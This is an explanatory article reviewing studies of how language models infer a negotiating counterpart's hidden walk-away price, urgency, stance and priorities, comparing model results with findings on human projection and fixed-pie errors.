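Zhang and colleagues explain on the project's website that the program penalises fast concessions to exploit eager bargainers. A model that concedes quickly therefore gets smaller concessions from its counterpart, and could mistake this for a higher walk-away price or a tougher stance.

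### How much the offers reveal

The formulas show how hard the inference is, even for someone who knows them. Suppose the counterpart is a neutral seller with an urgency of 0.5. Apart from a little noise, its opening price is

opening price = walk-away price + 0.85 × h × (100 − walk-away price)

where h is a number between 0.2 and 0.8 that the program picks at random. If the seller opens at $76, its walk-away price could be anything from $25 to $71. Zeng and Sycara's buyer learned much more from one offer, because it knew the usual markup.

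Later offers help, but slowly. Each one moves the seller part of the way from its last price to its walk-away price:

next price = last price − c × (last price − walk-away price)

For a neutral seller whose counterpart has not conceded recently, c is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency. A seller with a walk-away price of $40 and an urgency of 0.5 would drop from $80 to $69.60 and then to about $62. A seller with a walk-away price of $52 and an urgency of 0.9 would make the same first concession and then drop to about $63. The second offers differ by little more than a dollar, and even the steadiest families add random noise of about that size, so the buyer can't yet tell a patient seller with a low walk-away price from a hurried seller with a higher one.

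The difference matters because of the way the program accepts offers. It never accepts one below its walk-away price. For the seller with a floor of $40, the chance that it accepts a buyer's offer above that floor is

chance of acceptance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 6 × (offer − 40) ÷ 100 + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round ÷ 10))

Stance adds further terms, which are zero for a neutral seller in the Candid family if the buyer has been holding firm. In the fourth round, with an urgency of 0.5, this seller would always refuse $39 but would accept $45 about 52% of the time and $60 about 72% of the time. A buyer who knew the floor could offer slightly more than $40 and repeat the offer if the seller refused. Urgency matters much less, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the chance that the seller accepts $45 from 52% to 61%.

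### What the belief error measures

In each round the models state an estimate of the three traits along with their offer. The belief error is the average of three errors, so lower is better:

belief error = (price error + urgency error + stance error) ÷ 3

The price error is the distance between the estimated and true walk-away prices, divided by the width of the price range. The urgency error is the distance between the estimated and true urgency. For stance, the model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and the error is a form of Brier loss:

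stance error = ½ × Σ (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for the true stance and 0 for the other two. Suppose a model puts the walk-away price at $50 when it is really $40, and the urgency at 0.5 when it is really 0.7. It also gives neutral a probability of 60% and the other stances 20% each, but the counterpart is aggressive. Its errors are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.52, for a belief error of 0.27.

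An agent that never updated its beliefs would do about as well. If it gave each stance a probability of one third, its stance error would always be 0.333. If it also guessed $50 for every walk-away price and 0.5 for every urgency, those errors would average 0.25 each, assuming the true values were spread evenly over their ranges. Its belief error would then be 0.278. If the true values clustered moderately around the middle (as in a Beta(2, 2) distribution), the price and urgency errors would be about 0.19 each and the belief error about 0.24. A model could therefore score roughly 0.24 to 0.28 without learning anything about its counterpart.

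### Results for the 13 models

The table compares these errors with the models' surplus, measured as a share of the zone of agreement. If the seller would accept as little as $40 and the buyer would pay up to $70, a buyer who pays $50 captures $20 of the available $30, or 0.67. Failing to agree when a deal was possible counts as 0. Zhang and colleagues break down the belief error for ten of the models.

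| Model | Surplus | Belief error | Price error | Urgency error | Stance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 0.222 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 0.218 | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.326 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0.118 | 0.243 | 0.325 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 | 0.260 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 0.271 | 0.117 | 0.344 | 0.352 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.618 | 0.228 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.337 |
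| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 0.228 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 0.237 | 0.125 | 0.246 | 0.339 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 0.212 | 0.112 | 0.200 | 0.324 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 | 0.236 | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0.126 | 0.262 | 0.337 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.522 | 0.247 | 0.121 | 0.256 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0.215 | 0.192 | 0.345 |

By this measure, none of the models estimated its counterpart's private information accurately. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error, 0.212, but that is only moderately below what an inattentive agent would score, and several models fall within that agent's range.

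Stance was the largest source of error for every model in the breakdown. The stance errors were between 0.324 and 0.364, no better than rating the three stances equally likely. The stance a model rated most likely was correct in 42 to 46% of cases, except for GPT-4o-mini, which was correct in 39%. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time, and always answering "aggressive" would be correct about 41% of the time, because most Adversarial counterparts are aggressive.

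The newer models did much better on the counterpart's walk-away price, missing it by $11 to $13 on average, compared with $19 to $25 for an agent that always guessed $50. Some of that accuracy could come from each model knowing its own walk-away price. When a deal was possible, the two sides' limits were typically $17 to $32 apart, so an agent that always assumed a $25 gap in the right direction would miss by only about $7.50 without reading any offers. However, this rule would fail badly when no deal was possible, and the models did not know the typical gap.

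Averaging the three errors can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a larger average belief error than GPT-4o-mini but captured more than three times as much surplus. Its average is larger because it judged urgency very poorly, while its error on the walk-away price was about half of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's three errors look much like those of an agent that always guesses near the middle, which works fairly well for urgency.

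Among the other 12 models, the correlation between belief error and surplus is about −0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs and the ninth-highest surplus. Error in estimating the walk-away price alone correlates more strongly with surplus, at about −0.6 across the nine newer models for which it is available. This is as expected, since the walk-away price matters most for the deal, but the differences between most of these models are smaller than the margins of error.

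The models also made almost no deals when none was worth making. This is weak evidence about their estimates, because an agent can avoid a bad deal by refusing any price beyond its own limit. Recognising that no deal is possible would be better evidence of inference, but Opus 4.6 ended only 6% of these negotiations itself, and the counterpart walked away from nearly all the others. GPT-4o-mini ended all of them, but it also failed to reach a deal in nearly half of the negotiations where one was possible.

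### Beliefs over ten rounds

For all the newer models, the average belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, even though more evidence should make beliefs more accurate. Stance again accounted for most of the error.

The apparent failure to learn may come from how the average is calculated, since each round's figure covers only the negotiations still going on. Easy negotiations often end early. When selling and making the opening offer, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished in 2.1 rounds on average, and GLM-5.1 in 5.0. By the eighth or ninth round, mainly difficult counterparts remain, so the average error can rise even if the model learns something about each of them. In the 2024 study, Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by carrying forward the final scores of finished games. A fairer test of learning would follow the same negotiations from round to round.

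The selection could hide some learning, but probably not much. A model that recognised stance well should beat an even three-way split fairly easily, at least in the families whose messages convey stance, but the overall stance errors show no sign of this.

### Giving the model better information

To find out whether poor estimates were costing the models money, Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of negotiator:

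1. The ordinary model, which has to form its own beliefs.
2. The same model with the best possible estimate in each round. A separate program applies Bayes' rule to the counterpart's formulas and gives the model a likely range for the walk-away price, an expected urgency and a probability for each stance.
3. The same model with the counterpart's true traits.
4. A reference program that knows the formulas and calculates the best move from its own Bayesian beliefs.

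The total gap is the difference in earnings between the reference program and the ordinary model. The inference share is the part of that gap that closes when the model receives the best estimate of the counterpart's traits. The uncertainty share is the additional part that closes when it receives the true traits. The control share is the rest, and it reflects how well the model bargains once it knows those traits. Suppose a model earns $11 on its own, $11.50 with the best estimate and $14 with the true traits, while the reference program earns $15. Of the $4 gap, inference accounts for 12.5%, uncertainty for 62.5% and control for 25%.

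| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues state most of these shares in their discussion. The control shares for Opus 4.7 and Grok and the uncertainty share for GPT-4o-mini are each 100% minus the other shares in the row.

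The three stronger models improved little when given the best estimate the evidence allowed, but a lot when given the true values. Their main obstacle was therefore information that couldn't be inferred from the evidence. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the best estimate and hardly better with the true values, because it couldn't turn either into good offers.

The negative figure for Opus 4.7 means that the model, when given the true traits, earned more than the reference program did. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to the coarse grid on which the program calculates. A simpler reason is that the program, as they describe it, still works from probabilities, while the model in that condition is given the true traits. A control share of zero therefore doesn't show that Grok bargained perfectly.

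A small inference share also has several possible explanations. The model's own estimate may already have been good enough, the evidence may have been too weak for a better estimate to help, or the model may have been unable to make use of a list of probabilities. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding from a small share that the model's estimate of its counterpart was accurate. The stance errors are so large that the first explanation is unlikely to be sufficient on its own.

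### Which hidden trait is worth knowing

Another experiment gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini the information in stages, with 720 negotiations at each stage. The table shows the surplus each model captured when it saw only the counterpart's offers, not its messages.

| What the model was told | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The counterpart's formulas | 0.610 | 0.165 |
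| The formulas and the family | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| All of that, plus urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| All of that, plus the walk-away price | 0.967 | 0.182 |

Learning the counterpart's urgency and stance raised GPT-5's surplus by about 0.03, and learning the walk-away price raised it by another 0.33. Yet urgency and stance make up two thirds of the belief error, which helps explain why this error predicts surplus so poorly.

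GPT-4o-mini's problem was acting on information. When given full information, it reported the traits almost perfectly, with a belief error of 0.006, but captured only 18% of the surplus. GPT-5 reported them slightly less accurately, with an error of 0.026, but captured 97%. This suggests that self-reported beliefs in general can be a poor guide to how a model negotiates, because a model may write an estimate next to its offer without basing the offer on it.

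GPT-5 also improved without any extra information about its counterpart. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite its instructions, and its score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap between it and a program with full information. The score counted both surplus and walking away when no deal was possible. Most of the new instructions were general bargaining advice, such as opening about a fifth of the way in from the most favourable end of the price range and making smaller and smaller concessions.

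### Why informative messages seemed to hurt

The Candid and Taciturn families set their prices in the same way and differ only in their messages. The same is true of the Expressive and Strategic families. All 13 models did worse when the messages conveyed the counterpart's stance, although one would expect that to help. The drop ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining erratic.

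The paper's own results give some reason for doubt. It also tested three simple programs that, with each offer, concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to their own limit. These programs cannot read, so the messages should not affect them. But in the same comparison, calculated from the published scores, the program conceding 10% at a time scored 0.039 lower in the families with informative messages, the one conceding 1% scored 0.033 lower, and the one conceding 30% scored only 0.002 lower. This is probably because each family has its own random set of walk-away prices, and the sets for the Candid and Expressive families happened to be a little harder. Since all the models faced the same sets, harder sets would lower all 13 scores together.

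The same check weakens another of the study's findings. Ten of the 13 models did slightly worse in the families driven mostly by hidden traits, where good inference should help most, than in the families that react to the model's concessions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fail to use what they could infer. But the three simple programs, which infer nothing, show similar differences, ranging from a loss of 0.022 to a gain of 0.010, compared with a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.011 for the models.

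Switching the messages off is a better test of whether they do harm. In the experiment with staged information, where both conditions used the same hidden traits, GPT-5 captured 0.558 without messages and 0.522 with them. It also did 0.02 to 0.04 better without them at each of the next three stages. In a separate test, Grok 4.20 gained 0.042 without messages and Opus 4.6 gained 0.036, but only Grok's gain was clearly more than chance. GPT-4o-mini did better without messages in one experiment and worse in the other. Messages probably reduce what the stronger models capture a little, but by less than the comparison between families suggests.

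They also contained little useful information. GPT-5.2 isn't told the walk-away price when it writes them, so they can't reveal it. At best they convey the counterpart's stance, and even knowing the stance for certain helped GPT-5 very little. The result therefore doesn't show that language models would do better to ignore a person's mention of a budget or a rival quote.

### Real products and less predictable counterparts

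Zhang and colleagues repeated the main test for 11 of the models with price histories for 831 Amazon products. The models saw each product's description and usual price. The zone of agreement was much narrower, with a median width of 1.3% of the allowed price range instead of 24.6%. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two tests, and Opus 4.6 again came first, with a surplus of 0.710. The apparent harm from informative messages shrank, perhaps because the models relied on the usual price instead. The usual price helps a lot in this version because the study sets both sides' walk-away prices around it.

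The counterpart was still the same program, and its traits have narrow technical meanings. An aggressive seller, for instance, opens higher, concedes more slowly and responds in a particular way to firmness. A model may therefore read this program better or worse than it reads people. Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with copies of themselves, with other models and with people, which is closer to real use. But when the counterpart is free to behave in any way, it is again hard to tell whether the model or the counterpart caused a poor deal.

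All 13 models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well have smaller errors. But the reference calculations show that even the best possible estimate leaves considerable doubt about the walk-away price after a few noisy offers. When a negotiation covers several issues, the reservation value is even harder to estimate, because the agent must first know what each term is worth to its counterpart.

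## Inferring from the evidence versus assuming the other side is like oneself

An agent can be right about its counterpart's valuation without learning anything from the counterpart. For example, it can project its own preferences onto the counterpart instead of inferring them from what the counterpart says and offers. Projection gives correct answers whenever the two sides want similar things, so it is easy to mistake for inference in a test.

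### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose Erin is negotiating only two issues in a job offer, salary and holidays. Getting the salary she wants is worth 70 points to her, and getting the holidays she wants is worth 30. She talks to two employers, who both want to pay less and allow fewer days off. The first is short of money, so salary is worth 70 points to it and holidays 30, the same as for Erin. The second is short of staff, so holidays are worth 70 points to it and salary 30.

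If Erin assumes that everyone's priorities are like hers, she will say that salary matters most to both employers. She will be right only about the first, and she would have given the same answers if neither had said anything. She would get a perfect score on a test that included only employers like the first.

A researcher could find out what Erin is doing by keeping the conversations the same and changing her payoffs so that holidays are now worth 70 points to her. Her answers would stay the same if she had been inferring the employers' priorities from their words. If she had been projecting, she would now say that holidays matter most to the employers.

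Erin would also lose points by projecting, because she would treat the second negotiation as if it were the first. With the second employer, she could get her full salary and give up the holidays, which would be worth 70 points to each side. Meeting halfway on both issues would give each side only 50. No such trade exists with the first employer, because every deal is worth 100 points in total.

### The same mistake in people

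De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, a review of the psychology of negotiation, explains that negotiators who know nothing about the other side's priorities assume that it values the same things in the same way. They therefore expect conflict on every issue and see a "fixed pie", in which one side can gain only what the other loses. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) reports three experiments on this assumption. People thought that the issues they cared about were also important to their counterpart, whatever the counterpart wanted. In one experiment, their estimates of the counterpart's interests followed their own interests more closely than the counterpart's actual ones. Estimates became more accurate when the researchers directed people's attention to the counterpart's interests.

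People also expect conflict on issues where both sides want the same outcome. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes a company and its employees who both want more staff training. An employee who assumes that management is against it may settle for less training than either side wanted. Bazerman also describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which the two sides wanted the same outcome on two of the eight issues. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to reach that outcome on at least one of the two.

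Assuming the other side is like oneself seems to be a separate mistake from failing to see possible trades. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found the two errors unrelated. Most of their negotiators started by expecting completely opposed interests, and most of what they learned about the other side came in the first few minutes. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments in which people missed shared interests. Some people accepted a worse outcome even though they knew both sides wanted the same thing, so a bad deal doesn't always mean someone misread the counterpart.

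One of the few figures for how accurately people identify a counterpart's top priority comes from *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec, 2003). In the paper's first study, 24 students played university administrators dividing eight psychologists between two campuses. Each psychologist was worth a different number of points to each side, and the students tried to hide their values. After negotiating, 58% could name the psychologist their counterpart valued most, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

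The 58% figure is quite uncertain because it represents only 14 of 24 people. It may also be partly due to projection. The two sides' values had a correlation of 0.79, so students could have beaten a random guess by picking one of their own favourites, even though the two sides never had the same first choice.

### 160 negotiations with known answers

*Mind or Message?* tests language models for projection much as a researcher could test Erin. Its 40 scenarios are job offers and supplier contracts. Each has five issues with five possible levels, which makes 3,125 possible deals. Two of the issues matter more to one side than to the other, so the sides can trade. On the third issue, the sides want opposite things and care equally, and on the fourth they want the same thing. The fifth matters little to either side.

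Models from two unnamed families negotiated each scenario four times. They played each seating arrangement twice, once with instructions to describe their priorities honestly and once with permission to misrepresent them. They reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations, after about six turns on average.

On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, the agents did no better than chance. They agreed on that outcome in 23.4% of deals, compared with 24.8% for deals picked at random from those both sides would accept. The agents did slightly better than random on total value, losing 3.7 percentage points less.

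The researchers then froze the transcripts and gave them to a single language model, the reader. It received the list of issues, one side's private points and the whole conversation, and had to estimate the other side's priorities and reservation value. The researchers asked about both sides of all 160 negotiations in nine versions, for 2,880 probes in total. Each version changed only one factor.

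In the basic version, the reader named the counterpart's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Its rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.491, which means it ordered about three quarters of all pairs of issues correctly. It recognised the issue both sides agreed on in only 36.9% of cases.

Its estimates of the other side's reservation value missed by an average of 22.9 points out of 100, which is probably worse than always guessing 50. The study sets each side's reservation value at 30% of the most that side can score. If that maximum is 100 for both sides, both reservation values are 30, so always guessing 50 would miss by 20, and assuming the other side's value equals one's own would be exactly right.

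The reader seems to have almost always overestimated how much its counterpart needed. People make a similar mistake about prices. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated the size of the zone of agreement. The paper's explanation is that negotiators discover only some of their wrong guesses. If a seller would accept $40, a buyer who believes the limit is $30 will hear a refusal and reconsider, but a buyer who believes it is $50 may pay $50 and never learn of the mistake.

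Projection probably doesn't cause that bias. Owners tend to value a thing more highly than buyers do, and *Egocentric Empathy Gaps* proposes that they overestimate its value to buyers because they start from their own valuation. This projection would make the zone of agreement look too large.

### The same transcript with different payoffs

For the main test, the researchers presented the reader as an outside analyst with its own stake in deals of this kind. If they had changed a negotiator's payoffs instead, that negotiator's moves in the transcript would have made no sense. The analyst's priorities matched those of the party it had to assess in one version and were opposed to them in another. The transcript was the same in both.

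| The reader's own priorities | Top priority correct | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other party's | 66.6% | 0.554 |
| Left unchanged | 53.8% | 0.501 |
| Oppose the other party's | 51.6% | 0.435 |

The gap of 15 percentage points between the first and last rows (95% interval 10.9 to 19.1) is much too large to be chance. Nothing else had changed, so the reader was evidently projecting to some extent.

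It was also inferring. A reader that only projected would have been right every time in the first row and wrong every time in the last, while one that only inferred would have scored the same in both. The results fit a simple mixture in which the reader copies its own top priority 15% of the time and otherwise judges from the transcript, getting about 61% of those cases right:

matching priorities: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.61 ≈ 0.67

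opposed priorities: 0.85 × 0.61 ≈ 0.52

This mixture also explains why accuracy with unchanged priorities was so close to the last row. The two sides in these scenarios never share a top priority, so copying one's own top priority is always wrong there too. The reader may not have worked in exactly this way, but the figures suggest that projection accounts for a minority of its answers. The claim in *Mind or Message?* that projection "displaces inference" is therefore too strong. If anything, the reader relied on the evidence more than the people in the 2014 experiments did, although the measures differ.

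Starting from one's own preferences is sometimes reasonable. Most job candidates care about salary, so someone who knew nothing else about a candidate could sensibly begin with what they would want themselves. The researchers argue that a perfect reader would give the same answer in both versions, but this is true only if the reader knows that its own payoffs are no guide to the other party's. The reader's payoffs were a bad guide in these scenarios, but according to the paper's description, the prompts didn't include this information.

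The reader's payoffs had almost no effect on whether it noticed a shared interest. It recognised the issue both sides agreed on in 34.1% of cases when its priorities matched the other party's and in 35.3% when they were opposed. This is consistent with Thompson and Hastie's finding that missing a shared interest is a separate error.

The effect doesn't depend on which models wrote the transcripts. The gap was between 13.8 and 17.5 points for all four combinations of model family and seat. But a single model answered every probe, and a different model might project much more or much less.

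Using only one reader also undermines a comparison between negotiators and observers. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, found that neutral human observers were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. In *Mind or Message?*, the reader did about equally well as an analyst and as a negotiator. *Mind or Message?* concludes that taking part in a negotiation gives no advantage, but the "negotiator" was the same reader with a prompt that addressed it as a participant. It had only the transcript in both cases, so a difference would have been surprising.

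### Tone, seniority and confidence

The researchers also had the counterpart's messages rewritten to sound more assertive or more accommodating, without changing the offers. The reader correctly named the top priority 52.5% of the time with the assertive wording and 47.2% with the accommodating. Assertive wording may simply make it clearer what someone wants.

This score was 52.8% whether the counterpart was called senior or junior. However, the estimated reservation value was 1.1 points higher when the counterpart was called senior. The error rose by almost the same amount, which shows that the estimates were nearly always too high already.

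The reader's own payoffs thus had about three times as much effect as tone. But reversing someone's priorities is a much bigger change than rewording a few messages, so the ratio is weak evidence of which matters more in an ordinary negotiation. The effect of tone is also less certain. Its interval runs from 1.9 to 9.1 points, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

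The reader's stated confidence barely helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.537 when the top priority was right and 0.520 when it was wrong, and always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. Its overall average was close to the actual accuracy of roughly 54%. The bootstrap in *GENEGO* separated reliable rankings from unreliable ones far better. Although the tasks were different, this suggests that checking whether a model's answers are consistent is more informative than asking how sure it is.

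The agents lost 19.5% of the available value when they had to be honest and 21.6% when they were allowed to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance. Deception is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the poor deals. It could still have distorted the agents' estimates, but this can't be checked because the researchers don't report accuracy separately for the two conditions or measure how often the agents lied.

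### What the counterpart believes

In the last version, the researchers asked what the counterpart thought the agent's top priority was. The answer matched the counterpart's reported belief in 72.5% of cases, even though that belief was correct in only 51.2%.

The reader can't have reached 72.5% just by assuming that the counterpart knew the truth. Even if it predicted every correct belief, it must also have predicted at least 44% of the mistaken ones. The researchers conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track the preferences behind it.

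The same model answered for both sides, using the same transcript, so it may have predicted the counterpart's mistakes because it would have made them itself. This simpler explanation limits what the result can show about theory of mind. Using a different model for each side would help to separate the two.

In 68.8% of cases the reader's answer was the agent's true top priority, meaning it predicted that the counterpart had understood the agent correctly, but only 51.2% of counterparts had. People also overestimate how well their counterparts understand them. In the first study by Van Boven and colleagues, students estimated on average a 72% chance that their counterpart could name their favourite psychologist, when the true figure was 58%.

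Those students were trying to hide their preferences, but people who want others to know their priorities make the same mistake. In a second study, 240 business students negotiated over a new seaport in groups of six, in a game much like the sports-park scenario. The students who played the developer overestimated how many of the others had understood their priorities. Negotiators who make this mistake may stop explaining their priorities too early.

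### Accuracy and the quality of the deals

The researchers also split the 154 deals at the median accuracy to check whether deals were better when the estimates were more accurate. The more accurate group lost 20.0% of the available value and the less accurate group lost 21.3%. On the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, the more accurate group secured that outcome in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate group. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 90 deals and 12 of 64, a difference that could easily be chance.

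Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the reader made its estimates from finished transcripts, while the negotiators had to make their offers with only part of the transcript. The estimates are also verbal reports, which may not match how a model bargains. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini could state its counterpart's traits almost perfectly but still bargained badly. A negotiator may also respond to something it would not mention if asked.

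The scenarios are artificial and all have the same structure, with two issues that allow a trade and exactly one issue of every other type. Real negotiations are less regular, and the amount of projection could well differ in them.

### Tests in which both sides want similar things

Projection makes accuracy depend on which cases a researcher happens to choose. If s is the share of cases in which the two sides' priorities match, and the remaining cases are opposed, the reader in *Mind or Message?* would score

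accuracy = s × 66.6% + (1 − s) × 51.6%

A model that reads the conversation would score 51.6% if none of its counterparts shared its top priority, 59.1% if half did, and 66.6% if all did, although it would be no better at inference. The mix of cases could also make the ranking of models wrong. If 80% of counterparts shared the model's top priority, it would score 63.6%, while an agent that ignored the conversation and always named its own top priority would score 80%. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for parties with similar and opposed preferences.

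Projection is a particular concern for the 2024 results of Hua and colleagues, because the two players in their hard Deal or No Deal games had similar values. It could explain some of the models' apparent skill, and also the differences between them. Sonnet could have kept the true valuation more often than Opus by relying more on its own values, though there is no evidence that it did.

The results from *Mind or Message?* don't show how large this effect might be, because the models and games were different. The workflow may also have reduced projection by making each agent list every possible valuation before it narrowed them down. *Mind or Message?* similarly suggests having a model commit to a hypothesis about its counterpart before it sees its own payoffs, but the researchers haven't tested this.

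## Knowing what the other side wants versus gaining from it

Suppose Erin, who values salary at 70 points and holidays at 30, correctly works out that her second employer values them the other way round. She could trade the holidays for her full salary. But she might give up the holidays first, as a friendly gesture, and then meet the employer halfway on salary. That would leave her with 35 points and the employer with 85. She would have got 50 points if she had known nothing and met the employer halfway on both issues.

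The two sides together would still score 120 points instead of 100. Language models produced a milder version of this result when they bargained over cars.

### Telling one side what the other wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, researchers at Salesforce had two copies of the same model play the buyer and the seller of a car. They had to settle ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The weight each side gave each term was drawn at random for every negotiation. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

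In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a list of the counterpart's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible, but without exact weights. The prompt instructed the agent to use the counterpart's critical items as leverage and never to concede anything the counterpart valued without getting something in return.

The table shows the results for Qwen, with 100 negotiations per row. A utility of 0 is the worst contract a side could accept and 1 is its ideal.

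| Who received the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 standard errors, but the seller at least did not benefit from the information.

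DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016. When only the buyer had it, the buyer lost 0.013 and the seller gained 0.037. Only the first of these four changes is clearly larger than the noise.

The utilities cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If a failure counts as 0, giving Qwen's seller the list left the buyer no better off (0.56 instead of 0.57) and lowered the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rate varied widely between two runs of the version without lists, from 13% in one to 5% in the other. With DeepSeek, informing the seller didn't raise the failure rate.

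Sellers did worse than buyers in every row, and the results for individual terms explain why. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got almost nothing in return, as the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way instead. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility, while those four terms, colour and accessories made up much of the rest, so a buyer could have paid noticeably more for the right car and still been happy with the deal.

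### What the informed agents believed

The sellers might have ignored the list. To check, the researchers looked at the reasoning traces, the text these models write before they reply. Another language model read each trace and turned remarks about the counterpart into pairs of a term and a direction, such as "price, lower". A pair counted as correct if the term was among the five that mattered most to the counterpart and the direction was right.

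By the middle of the negotiation, the informed buyers had more than 70% of their pairs correct. The informed sellers' accuracy rose more slowly but also ended well above that of sellers without the list. In one trace, written before anyone had made an offer, a buyer noted that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service, which were the three things with the most weight for that seller.

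This is weak evidence that the models can infer preferences, because the informed agents could copy the answers from their prompts. Agents without the list are a better test. They also beat chance, but they could get some answers right without paying attention to the conversation, since every buyer in the study wanted a lower price and every seller a higher one. The traces do show that the informed agents noticed the list, because they wrote down what the counterpart wanted, but this didn't help them bargain better.

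### Concessions with nothing in return

The researchers also compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They first measured how far the new offer moved towards what the agent thought its counterpart wanted:

concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here Δ is the change in a term, as a fraction of its range, and d is +1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if it thinks the counterpart wants less. The sum covers every term that the agent mentioned when it reasoned about the counterpart. They then measured how far the offer moved towards the agent's own K top priorities:

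own gain = (1 ÷ K) × Σ (s × Δ)

where s is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent itself prefers.

Suppose a seller's two top priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value, and it believes the buyer wants a lower price. If it cuts the price by 10% of the range and gets nothing in return, its concession is 0.10 and its own gain is −0.10 ÷ 2 = −0.05. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 30% of the range in return for the price cut, its own gain is (−0.10 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.10.

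When agents made concessions, their gain was typically close to zero or negative. If only one side had the list, that side tended to gain less. The researchers conclude that agents concede without getting anything in return.

A low own gain is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because even a good negotiator who opens with an ambitious demand has to make less favorable offers later. The reward for a concession should appear in the counterpart's next offer, which own gain doesn't measure. The comparison between informed and uninformed agents is more convincing because this problem affects both.

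Qwen's sellers generally set terms in the direction they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers generally set terms against what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek's agents accommodated the other side in both roles.

### Opening prices and forced trades

In the 123 sedan deals, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price, but it tracked the first price proposed. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence of this effect because the researchers set the opening price themselves. When the seller of a camera opened at $520 instead of $550, the average final price was lower by about $12 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, $15 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

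*LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compared four models with human negotiators. People adapted to how much leverage they had, while the models opened at the extremes of the zone of agreement and aimed for fixed points regardless of leverage.

The Salesforce researchers tried to correct the car negotiators with a template. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package combining the two. When both sides had the lists, the template raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The template should have helped if the agents were only forgetting to ask for something.

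In one exchange, a buyer proposed a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include the accessories if the trade-in allowance went back to $5,000. Each package made sense on its own, but the seller's ruled out the $7,000 allowance the buyer had just asked for.

Giving lists to both sides, without the template, made deals more efficient. The average distance from an efficient contract fell from 0.084 to 0.053 for Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 for DeepSeek. So the models used the information to find more efficient deals, but they were bad at using it to get more for themselves.

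### Predicting the counterpart's next move

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants may still not know how the counterpart will react to an offer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a paper from Microsoft Research, tested these two skills separately. It presents SocialRL, a method for training language models to negotiate, and applies it to Qwen3-4B, a very small model.
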